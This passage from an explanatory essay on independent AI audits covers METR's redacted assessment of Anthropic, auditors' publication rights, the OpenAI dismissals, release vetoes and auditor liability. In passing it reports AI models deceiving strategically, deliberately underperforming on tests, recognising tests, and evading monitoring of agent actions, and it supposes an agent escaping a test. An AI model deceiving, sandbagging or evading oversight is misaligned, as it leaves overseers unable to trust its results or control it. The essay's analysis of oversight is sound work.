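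In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It found no evidence of an obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as new information arrived and was not confident that its latest view was right.

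### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. thezvi reported that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible obstacles and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

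METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. Its agreement also let it disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR had published its approach to such assessments on 14 October. It wants developers to let assessors disclose redactions and limits on access, interview staff privately and publish promptly. Its more demanding aim, which it calls transparency about evidence, is for outsiders to be able to judge the evidence themselves, compare it with evidence from elsewhere and reach their own conclusions. By METR's own account, the Anthropic assessment did not achieve this, and the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more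 than is ideal for such an important question.

The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence was hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have read the same evidence differently. Someone who trusts only the public evidence could defend a figure of 1.1, meaning very little had changed.

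Readers have some reason to accept METR's judgement. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the evidence was strong enough to change its mind. METR also took no payment. But readers still cannot check whether it interpreted the hidden data correctly.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which he shared. He acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would have been commercially sensitive and might have given others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought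 Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

The roadmap argument is good, because METR was worried about rapid AI development and a guide to Anthropic's methods could spread it to every competitor. But a company that cared only about its competitors would have removed the same evidence, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Readers can therefore infer very little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions. Anthropic did let METR publish the main conclusion. That conclusion was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, although some investors may have liked it.

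McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. If that analysis included any of the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's report, removing it would look less necessary, and Anthropic would have chosen which parts the public saw first.

A right to declare redactions can also help a developer. Wijk and colleagues were able to open their report on the Hugging Face attack by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Without that right, readers of both reports would have had to guess how much was missing, and they might have guessed wrong about OpenAI.

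METR's embedded team at Anthropic has better terms than the team that studied the acceleration. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic has given up the right to block the embedded team's assessments and may ask it to remove only information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. These terms might not have protected the evidence on acceleration from removal, because Anthropic might have argued that some of it fell into one of those categories.

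### Apollo's rules for evidence from staff

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is meant to limit the reasons OpenAI can give for removing material. Apollo will write two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms, which thezvi quotes, Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

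This rule is useful but hard to enforce. Almost any damaging finding about an unreleased model contains some confidential detail, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality as a reason to remove it. Apollo could look for inconsistency in what OpenAI removes. If OpenAI let it publish a chart showing that one training run rewarded honest behaviour, but removed the same kind of chart for a run that rewarded deception, OpenAI would have difficulty justifying the difference on grounds of confidentiality.

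The agreement sets stricter rules for publishing what employees say than for publishing what documents show. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the missing attestation limits the conclusions.

For example, an engineer at Larkfield might tell the auditor that the company's monitoring system was off for three weeks in January. Under the rule, the auditor would then ask Larkfield for an attestation. If Larkfield gives one, the auditor can publish the fact. If Larkfield refuses, the auditor can search the monitoring records for a gap and publish what it finds. If Larkfield did not keep those records, or never gave the auditor access to them, readers learn only that the company declined to confirm something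 the auditor wanted to report.

There are good reasons for such a rule. The engineer may have misremembered, or may have meant a test system that no customer used. An attestation also puts Larkfield on record, which would make it harder to deny the gap later. But the auditor has to tell Larkfield what it has heard, and if only four people knew about the gap, Larkfield could probably work out who had mentioned it.

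Transluce, by contrast, cannot share with the public any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Transluce is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, so it could still expose a faulty test by demonstrating its fault on a released model. If the fault appeared only in the newest internal model, OpenAI would learn about it but the public would not, even though the newest models are often the most capable.

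### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also decide what an auditor learns, and they may say less if they fear losing their jobs. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company told reporters that an internal investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

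Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

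Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a letter in which the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

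OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. The company said the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It also said that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for raising them. It did not describe the breach, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

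Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both sides could be sincere, because an employee assigned to help an auditor may think that passing on a document is part of the job, while the company's security team considers it a serious violation.

The effect on other employees depends more on whether they know what is safe to say than on who was right. Wang wrote that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups would now fear being next, "without being told why". OpenAI responded that many of its researchers already work productively with such groups. But it had not publicly explained what the three had done wrong, so their former colleagues could not learn from its statement what to avoid.

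When employees become more cautious, an auditor can be much less likely to hear about a problem. Suppose five Larkfield engineers know about a problem, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it. The auditor then has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If a colleague's dismissal reduces each engineer's chance to 10%, the auditor's chance falls to 41%. There is no evidence yet of how much the dismissals at OpenAI changed behaviour there, and employees who have become more careful have little reason to say so.

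Clear written rules on what employees may share with auditors would help honest employees, but also make it easier for a company to justify firing someone who broke them. UA.News reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. OpenAI is stricter and does not let unapproved employees discuss a problem privately with Apollo's team.

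### When no report appears

A developer with the right to approve publication can also block a whole report. Readers who knew to expect a report should draw a different conclusion from its absence than readers who did not.

In the hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe. Audits correctly flag 140 of these and wrongly flag 80 of the 800 safe ones. Suppose developers publish all the clean reports and withhold the 220 adverse ones. If readers know that every model was audited, they can infer that a missing report was adverse, though they can't see its details. A model without a published report then has a 140 in 220 chance, or 64%, of being unsafe.

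Now suppose auditors examine only half of the models, chosen at random, and readers cannot tell which. The 500 unaudited models include 100 unsafe ones. Developers withhold 110 adverse reports on the audited models, and 70 of those reports concern unsafe models. Readers therefore see no report for 610 models, of which 170 (28%) are unsafe.

Developers with adverse reports gain from this confusion because their models look much safer than they are. Developers that never had an audit lose a little, since readers who would otherwise put the risk at 20% now put it at 28%.

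Developers should therefore announce an audit before they know its result. If they could wait, they would announce only the audits that went well, and the public could not tell the other audited models from those that were never audited. The announcement should name the auditor, the model and the question, and give a date by which the report is due. Without a date, a developer can always say that the report is on its way. OpenAI named its four assessors and their subjects in November, before their reports were due, but did not specify how long METR's or Goodfire's work would last, so it would be hard to tell when a report from either of them was late.

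A report can be missing for a legitimate reason. If developers in the first example also withheld a random 10% of the clean reports for genuine security reasons, the chance that a model without a report was unsafe would fall from 64% to 49%. A developer with a good reason for delay would want readers to know it, and readers would be more likely to believe the reason if the auditor confirmed it.

Announcements cannot stop a developer from publishing a misleading summary. Suppose developers described half of the adverse results as mildly as Larkfield did. The public would see reassuring accounts of 890 models, of which 130, or 14.6%, would be unsafe. With honest reports, 7.7% of the models with a clean report were unsafe. An auditor needs at least the right to object publicly to the developer's wording.

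Developers might also commission fewer audits if they had to announce each one. While audits remain voluntary, a company that suspected an audit would go badly could avoid embarrassment by not commissioning one. This is a real drawback of requiring announcements, though readers who know that a model had no audit can at least stop assuming that it passed one.

### Who should decide what stays secret?

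Withholding some details, such as which pathogen questions Larkfield's model answered well, protects the public. An auditor can usually leave out such details and still publish its conclusion, since knowing that a model scored 51 out of 100 would not help anyone build a weapon.

This kind of secrecy can often be temporary, too. METR and Redwood found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and publishing the method while it still worked would have been reckless. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in use, although METR and Redwood had not verified this. Once someone has checked the fixes, there is much less reason to keep the method secret.

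Trade secrets are harder to handle because they may be the evidence itself. To show that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR would need to explain which parts have become faster and why, which competitors would also like to know. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this overlap was a key cause of disputes over redactions. Delaying publication helps less here than it does with security holes, because a training method may take two years to lose its commercial value, while people deciding how to respond to faster AI development need the evidence now.

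A smaller group could read the parts of an audit that are withheld from the public. thezvi urges Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then judge the evidence without giving it to every competitor, but sharing it with more people would make it easier to steal. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

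Another proposal is to let a neutral reviewer decide what to redact. The developer would mark the passages it wanted to remove and explain the harm each could cause. The auditor would explain why readers needed them. The reviewer could then allow a redaction, refuse it, or ask for a less revealing version, such as a range instead of an exact figure. Larkfield could probably persuade a reviewer to hide the pathogen questions, but it would struggle to justify hiding the score.

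Finding a suitable reviewer would be the hardest part. Someone who can tell whether a chart reveals a training method has probably worked for a developer. If the developer also chose and paid the reviewer, the reviewer would have a conflict of interest too. Even a reviewer without a conflict might be too cautious, because people would blame them for a harmful leak but rarely notice an unnecessary redaction.

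A reviewer could start by giving non-binding opinions. For example, they might announce that 12 of Larkfield's 40 redactions seemed unjustified, without revealing the redacted material. METR's embedded team can already challenge Anthropic's redactions in public, but it is a party to the dispute and will want Anthropic's cooperation next year. A reviewer who needed nothing from the developer could be blunter.

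## Does an unfavourable finding change what the developer does?

Even if Larkfield's auditor had been free to publish and every customer had read about the score of 51, Larkfield could still have put the model on sale on 1 March, because nothing in the contract tied the release to the result. An advisory auditor like this one reports what it found, and the developer decides what to do. A blocking auditor must approve a model before the developer may release it. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have published deal with access and publication, and they give no auditor a veto.

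### Advice and vetoes

Larkfield might ignore an auditor's advice even if it fully believed the auditor. Suppose the audit convinces Larkfield that its model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and that the stronger safeguards would remove this risk. Building them would delay the release by two months and cost $30 million in lost sales. A disaster would do $10 billion of damage, but Larkfield is worth $2 billion and can't lose more than that.

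For the public, the delay is worth it, since it costs $30 million and avoids an expected loss of $100 million. Larkfield's own expected loss is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, so it does better by releasing on time. Its conflict of interest remains even though the auditor was honest. Publishing the finding might change Larkfield's decision. If worried customers would take away $15 million of business, releasing on time would cost Larkfield $35 million, more than the $30 million cost of delay, and it would wait.

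A veto would take the decision away from Larkfield, but it would also give Larkfield more to gain from a lenient auditor. A bad finding would cost Larkfield $30 million if it stopped the release, but would cause some embarrassment if Larkfield could ignore it. A developer that chooses its own auditor would therefore have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient one, so a veto works best when someone else appoints the auditor.

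Auditors' mistakes would also cost more. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 models, auditors wrongly flagged 80 safe ones. If delaying each of those releases cost $30 million, the total would be $2.4 billion, and developers could reasonably demand a second test or an appeal.

Even a well-designed veto over releases would not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The danger that AI will speed up AI research too quickly begins when the developer's own staff start using a model, which may be months before anyone else can.

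### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for this danger. Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version it gave METR was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private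 version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's best guess was below two in both versions, so they do not contradict each other. But someone who read only the public version would have thought the threshold was still some way off, when Anthropic privately considered it a close call. Trade secrets can't easily explain the difference, since admitting uncertainty gives competitors no method to copy. In Anthropic's favour, METR could point out the gap only because the company had shown it the private version.

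In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold for extra precautions by then. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the extra precautions were due. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further after reading METR's longer study of Anthropic's research speed. She wrote, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

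Anthropic's public reply was the post in which Sam McCandlish, a founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions. About the speed-up, he wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". The passages Brinsa reports include no decision about the threshold and no new safeguard. Anthropic may have already finished the security and monitoring work, or sped it up without announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR's finding changed what Anthropic did.

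METR also published the finding late, 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it made progress in those weeks that would previously have taken more than seven months. METR may have shared its doubts privately before publishing.

When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the outcome depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. If a developer's best estimate of its speed-up is 1.9, with a standard error of 0.3, there is about a 37% chance that the true figure is above 2. The developer can wait if precautions are due only when the best estimate reaches 2, but if they are due unless it is at least 90% sure that the true figure is below 2, they fell due when the estimate passed 1.6. The stricter rule suits an early warning better, because preparing a few months too soon usually does less harm than preparing too late.

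Anthropic decides which rule applies to its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its safety framework since the previous report. There may have been good technical reasons for the update, but the company revised the threshold and judged its own models against it in the same document.

### Reviews that arrive after the release

METR's earlier reviews did lead Anthropic to revise what it had written. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, then a revised version it received on 3 March, and it expected the public report to change accordingly. METR also expected Anthropic to change its broader risk report for February. In May it published its original review of that report together with an updated one that took account of the expected changes.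 Even with those changes, METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

By then customers had been using Opus 4.6 for three months. Anthropic released it on 5 February, five weeks before METR published the first of these reviews. METR's criticism could improve Anthropic's explanation of why the model was safe to release, and perhaps its reasoning about the next model, but it came too late to affect the release.

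Anthropic seems willing to let outsiders comment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their whole review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, a company can be open to comments without promising to act on them.

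### Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 before its release and so had a chance to influence that release. But it "declined to provide any formal assessment", according to *A Science of Scheming*, its page of published findings. Apollo's preliminary tests had found no "instances of egregious misalignment", according to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026), but the model recognised tests too often for its good behaviour in them to mean much.

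Anthropic released the model anyway. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that the system card treated Apollo's refusal as a minor procedural detail when it should have been cause for alarm. In the same card, Anthropic describes its own "comprehensive alignment assessment", which covered subjects including sabotage and the model's awareness of being tested. These tests may have justified the release, but without a verdict from Apollo, readers had to rely more on the company's own judgement, which an outside test should help them avoid.

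Apollo's refusal was similar to a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion, because Apollo neither passed nor failed the model. An auditor issues a disclaimer when they cannot get enough evidence to judge a company's accounts and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole. An adverse opinion, by contrast, states that the accounts are wrong.

The consequences are very different, though. The SEC does not accept accounts with a disclaimer as properly audited, so a listed company has to find the missing evidence or break the rules. Anthropic faced no such requirement, so it had little commercial reason to postpone the launch while Apollo designed better tests.

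AI developers could fairly reply that a company can usually find its missing invoices, whereas there may be no known way to build a capable model that does not recognise tests. Blocking a release after every refusal could delay a harmless model indefinitely. As a compromise, the auditor could get a fixed extension after a refusal, say four weeks, and access to records of how the model had behaved in real work inside the company.

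### Findings that led to changes

In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 after finding that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Anthropic released a later version that May and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's published assessment covers only the early version.

In this case, an auditor gave very unwelcome advice and the developer published it. The case is weaker evidence that the advice changed the release, because developers routinely keep training a model after sending an early version to testers. Anthropic might never have planned to sell the version that Apollo tested.

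OpenAI gives a well-documented example from gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and train further. The company tried to train the model to reach the "High" level of danger in biology or cybersecurity, to find out whether a malicious user could do so. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the expensive work themselves. The assessors recommended improvements over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final training process in response, listed the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

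OpenAI also invited biologists to try their own scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answered any request. The biologists scored how much help the models would give an expert compared with a novice, and OpenAI used the scores in its overall assessment before release. OpenAI does not say what it would have done if the scores had been worse.

The table shows who has confirmed that each change took place.

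| Outside finding | What the developer changed | Who reports the change |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo advised against releasing an early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic released a later version with less deception | Only Anthropic, as to the improvement |
| Assessors criticised the method for testing gpt-oss | OpenAI altered the method | Only OpenAI, with a list of what it adopted |
| METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Anthropic drafted a revised report | METR |
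| METR and Redwood found ways past OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | OpenAI repaired the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use | Only OpenAI |

In these cases the developers changed a model, a test, a document and a monitoring system, all of which could make people safer. But no developer in these cases is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a planned release because of an auditor. OpenAI writes that outside assessments have "shaped deployment decisions", though none of its examples is a release it delayed or cancelled.

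### Why successes are hard to count

A finding changes a release if the developer would have acted differently without it, but there is no public record of what developers would otherwise have done. Developers also choose which examples to publish, and they have more reason to describe cases where they took an expert's advice than cases where they overruled it.

Apollo's own records also can't show how often its warnings have stopped a release. Its page summarises its findings from 16 system cards, and developers publish system cards for models they have decided to release. If a warning from Apollo had led a developer to abandon a model, that warning would probably not appear on the page.

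Developers have released models with worrying test results. Apollo reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex achieved near-perfect scores in tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, outperforming the human baselines. Apollo also found evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed in tests. These results were not necessarily reasons to withhold either model, since a model that can sabotage research may have no tendency to do so. But without an agreed consequence for a given result, an outsider cannot say whether the developer should have acted differently.

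Audits could also work without producing any bad findings. A developer that expects Apollo to test for deception may look for it first and fix what it finds, and Apollo's clean report would then not show the audit's benefit. The developer might instead train the model to pass Apollo's kind of test, which would produce the same clean report without making the model any safer.

Developers could provide better evidence of whether findings change their decisions by writing down their plans before each audit. Larkfield, for example, could give its auditor a dated note saying that it will release on 1 March with standard safeguards. If the actual release differed, Larkfield would have to explain why. After 20 such audits, outsiders could at least compare the number of bad findings with the number of changed plans. Developers might write cautious plans to leave room for an impressive change, but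 a vague or unusually cautious note would be easy to spot when compared with the company's marketing schedule.

### Tying findings to action

A developer can bind itself to respond to findings without giving its auditor a full veto. The mildest way is to promise to answer each finding in writing before release, much as OpenAI answered the recommendations about gpt-oss. Under such a promise, Larkfield would have had to explain in its own name why a score of 51 did not reach a threshold of 50. This takes little effort and leaves technical decisions with people who know the model, but a poor answer has few consequences if only the auditor reads it.

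Auditors could also report straight to the board, so that managers who want the launch cannot soften a finding before the board sees it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's framework gives senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust each a chance to veto major advances in capability. The trust is the most promising check of the three, because its members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. It could also have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. At a company without such a trust, the directors answer to the shareholders, who would bear the cost of any delay.

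A safety framework can go further and fix the response in advance. Larkfield's could state that a score of 50 or more from the auditor requires stronger safeguards, whatever Larkfield's staff think of the questions. Such triggers work well while test results are clear, but the results for Opus 4.6 were becoming less so. The LessWrong critique points out that one experimental set-up using the model sped up a task 427-fold, when the threshold for that task was 100-fold. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model could not yet do research autonomously, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. The company acknowledged that it was in a "gray zone" where it could no longer straightforwardly rule the capability out.

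Anthropic might have been right to trust its employees over a single test. But a trigger doesn't bind a developer that can set it aside whenever its staff disagree with the result. The framework could require the auditor to agree before the developer disregards a result, and could bar the developer from changing a threshold for any model already under test. Otherwise, as thezvi observes of Anthropic's framework, the company can rewrite its promises at any time, and outsiders have to trust it not to do so for convenience.

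The strongest of these measures would require the auditor to notify a regulator of serious findings when it notifies the developer. Larkfield could then no longer keep the finding to itself, even if trade secrets prevented publication. In Gujarat, the regulator's threat to close the worst polluters gave them a reason to clean up after an honest audit. A regulator without such powers, or staff who understood the finding, could do little about it. If the regulator could postpone the release, Larkfield would have to defend its reading of the score to someone who would not lose sales from a delay.

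## Who is responsible when an audited system causes harm?

Suppose someone uses Larkfield's model to grow a dangerous pathogen, and 200 people fall ill. The victims will want compensation, and a court will have to decide who owes it. A regulator will ask whether Larkfield broke any rules, and might have been able to fine the company for that even if nobody had fallen ill. Customers and newspapers will blame whoever they think should have stopped the release, whatever the court and the regulator decide.

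An audit can change one kind of responsibility without changing the others. Larkfield's audit might convince the public that the company had been careful without helping it in court. By contrast, the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, but the firm's clients did not come back. Regulatory duties are the hardest to pass on. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, even if they hire an auditor.

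### When hiring an expert is enough

A person who owes others a duty of care usually has to act as a reasonable person would, which sometimes means hiring a specialist. In *Haseldine v Daw*, an English case from 1941, a lift fell down its shaft and injured a visitor. The landlord knew nothing about lifts and had hired competent engineers to maintain this one. The Court of Appeal decided that he had done enough, but that the engineers were liable because they had repaired the lift carelessly.

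Larkfield would find it hard to use the landlord's argument. Its staff know much more about the model than an auditor who spent five days with it. The auditor's approval is also a poor excuse because Larkfield withheld the January score of 53, which the auditor needed to see.

Some duties are also non-delegable, meaning that the person who owes them remains responsible even after carefully choosing an expert to carry them out. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver hit another car when her brakes failed. A mechanic had overhauled them three months earlier, and she had no reason to suspect a fault. The California Supreme Court held her liable anyway, because a car with bad brakes is so dangerous that its owner must answer for the mechanic's mistakes. The injured driver could collect from her without pursuing the mechanic, and she could try to recover the money from the mechanic herself.

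No court appears to have decided whether a developer can meet its duty to test an advanced AI model by hiring a competent contractor, as with lift maintenance, or remains liable for the contractor's negligence, as with brake maintenance in *Maloney*. The question may come up soon. ITPro has reported that "misconfigurations" by Irregular, an outside testing firm, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If an AI agent escapes from a badly configured test and damages another company's systems, the developer will want to blame the contractor. Under the reasoning in *Maloney*, the damaged company could still recover from the developer.

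Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for serious errors in the accounts it publishes for the sale, even if it was careful. Its directors, however, have a defence if they relied on the auditor's opinion and had no reasonable ground to doubt it. Under a similar rule for AI, Larkfield's directors could use their reliance on a thorough audit as a defence, but the company could not.

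### Who can sue the auditor?

Larkfield has a contract with its auditor and could sue over careless work, but it has little reason to complain about a lenient audit, at least until the disaster. The people who fell ill have a reason to sue, but they have no contract with the auditor.

The leading American case on this problem is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and gave it 32 signed copies to show banks and other lenders. The accounts showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a lender, relied on the certificate and lost its money. New York's highest court ruled that Ultramares could not sue the accountants for ordinary negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".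 But he allowed a fraud claim to proceed, and wrote that very careless work could be evidence that the accountants did not genuinely believe what they certified.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. It claimed that the audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had made a loss. The judges held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because the law required the audit to help shareholders as a group supervise the company's managers, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. To establish a new duty of care, a claimant would generally have to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the relationship with the defendant was close enough, and that imposing a duty was fair.

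An investor who lost money when Larkfield's shares fell would therefore probably have a weak claim against the auditor, unless the auditor had written its report for that investor or a statute gave investors the right to sue. In the 1933 act, Congress gave buyers of newly issued shares the right to sue the company's accountants.

Courts are more willing to compensate people for physical injuries than for bad investments. The visitor in *Haseldine* had no contract with the lift engineers but could still sue them. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for carelessly endorsing them, although it had neither made nor sold the shoes.

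Physical damage is not always enough, however. In 1995 the House of Lords considered the case of a ship that sank with its cargo after a safety surveyor approved temporary repairs to its cracked hull. The judges decided that the surveyor's organisation owed the cargo's owners no duty, partly because it worked for public safety and might become too defensive if it had to insure against such claims. An AI auditor could make the same argument. Larkfield's victims would reply that their case involved harm to people rather than property, and that they had no chance to insure themselves or negotiate terms. They would have a reasonable case but could not be confident of winning.

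### Caps and indemnities

Professional firms often limit what a client can recover from them. If Larkfield's contract caps the auditor's liability at its $500,000 fee, Larkfield cannot recover more than that, even if the auditor's carelessness costs Larkfield $50 million. The cap does not bind the people who fell ill, because they never agreed to it.

An indemnity can also protect the auditor from outsiders' claims, with Larkfield promising to repay any compensation the auditor owes them. In the earlier calculation, discovery of a lenient audit would cost Larkfield's auditor $20 million. If that whole sum were compensation covered by the indemnity, leniency would cost the auditor almost nothing. The promise is least reliable after the worst disasters, because they could bankrupt Larkfield and leave it unable to repay the auditor.

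The SEC does not treat an accountant as independent if a client has agreed to cover the cost of the accountant's negligence. No AI developer or auditor appears to have published a liability cap or an indemnity. OpenAI's published contract excerpts cover topics such as payment and confidentiality. Readers of an audit would benefit from knowing who pays if it is wrong, and disclosing this would reveal nothing about the model.

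### The PIP breast implants

A dispute over breast implants shows what can happen when victims seek compensation from the auditor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel but secretly filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. The company collapsed, and a court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

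European law required PIP to have an outside body assess its design documents and quality system. PIP chose and paid the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, always with advance notice. During that time it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the visits, and TÜV has always maintained that it was also a victim of the fraud.

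PIP was insolvent, so many women sought compensation from TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in the German courts, which asked the European court what the law required of TÜV. The European court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a product might not meet the rules, it had to take every step necessary to do its job. The court left each country to decide whether patients could sue a certifier that failed to do this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim.

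French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. Much of the argument in France concerned PIP's purchases of the approved gel. A company selling so many implants should have been buying far more of it, and a check of the purchasing records could have exposed the shortfall.

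The European court's test protects victims when an auditor sees a warning and ignores it, but it also means an auditor faces less legal risk if it never sees the warning. Larkfield's auditor had no access to internal records, so nobody could accuse it of ignoring the score of 53. If it had negotiated for those records and then misread them, it might have been liable. An auditor worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer a narrow contract, as would a developer with something to hide. The EU addressed this problem in 2017 by requiring medical device certifiers to make surprise visits.

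### What protection does California's SB 813 give?

A 2025 California bill would have given audited developers a very strong defence against lawsuits. SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney proposed in March, would have directed the attorney general to license private bodies to certify AI models. Anyone sued over injury or damage from a certified model could have defeated the claim by pointing to the certificate, unless they had caused the harm intentionally. This defence would have covered companies that used the model as well as its developer.

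The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, described a hypothetical company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The analysis warned that companies would have a reason to avoid looking for dangers, because knowing about them could make a later accident look intentional. It also noted that Fathom, the nonprofit sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

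McNerney agreed in April to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care. Later versions weakened the protection much further.

| Version | Who would do the checking | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
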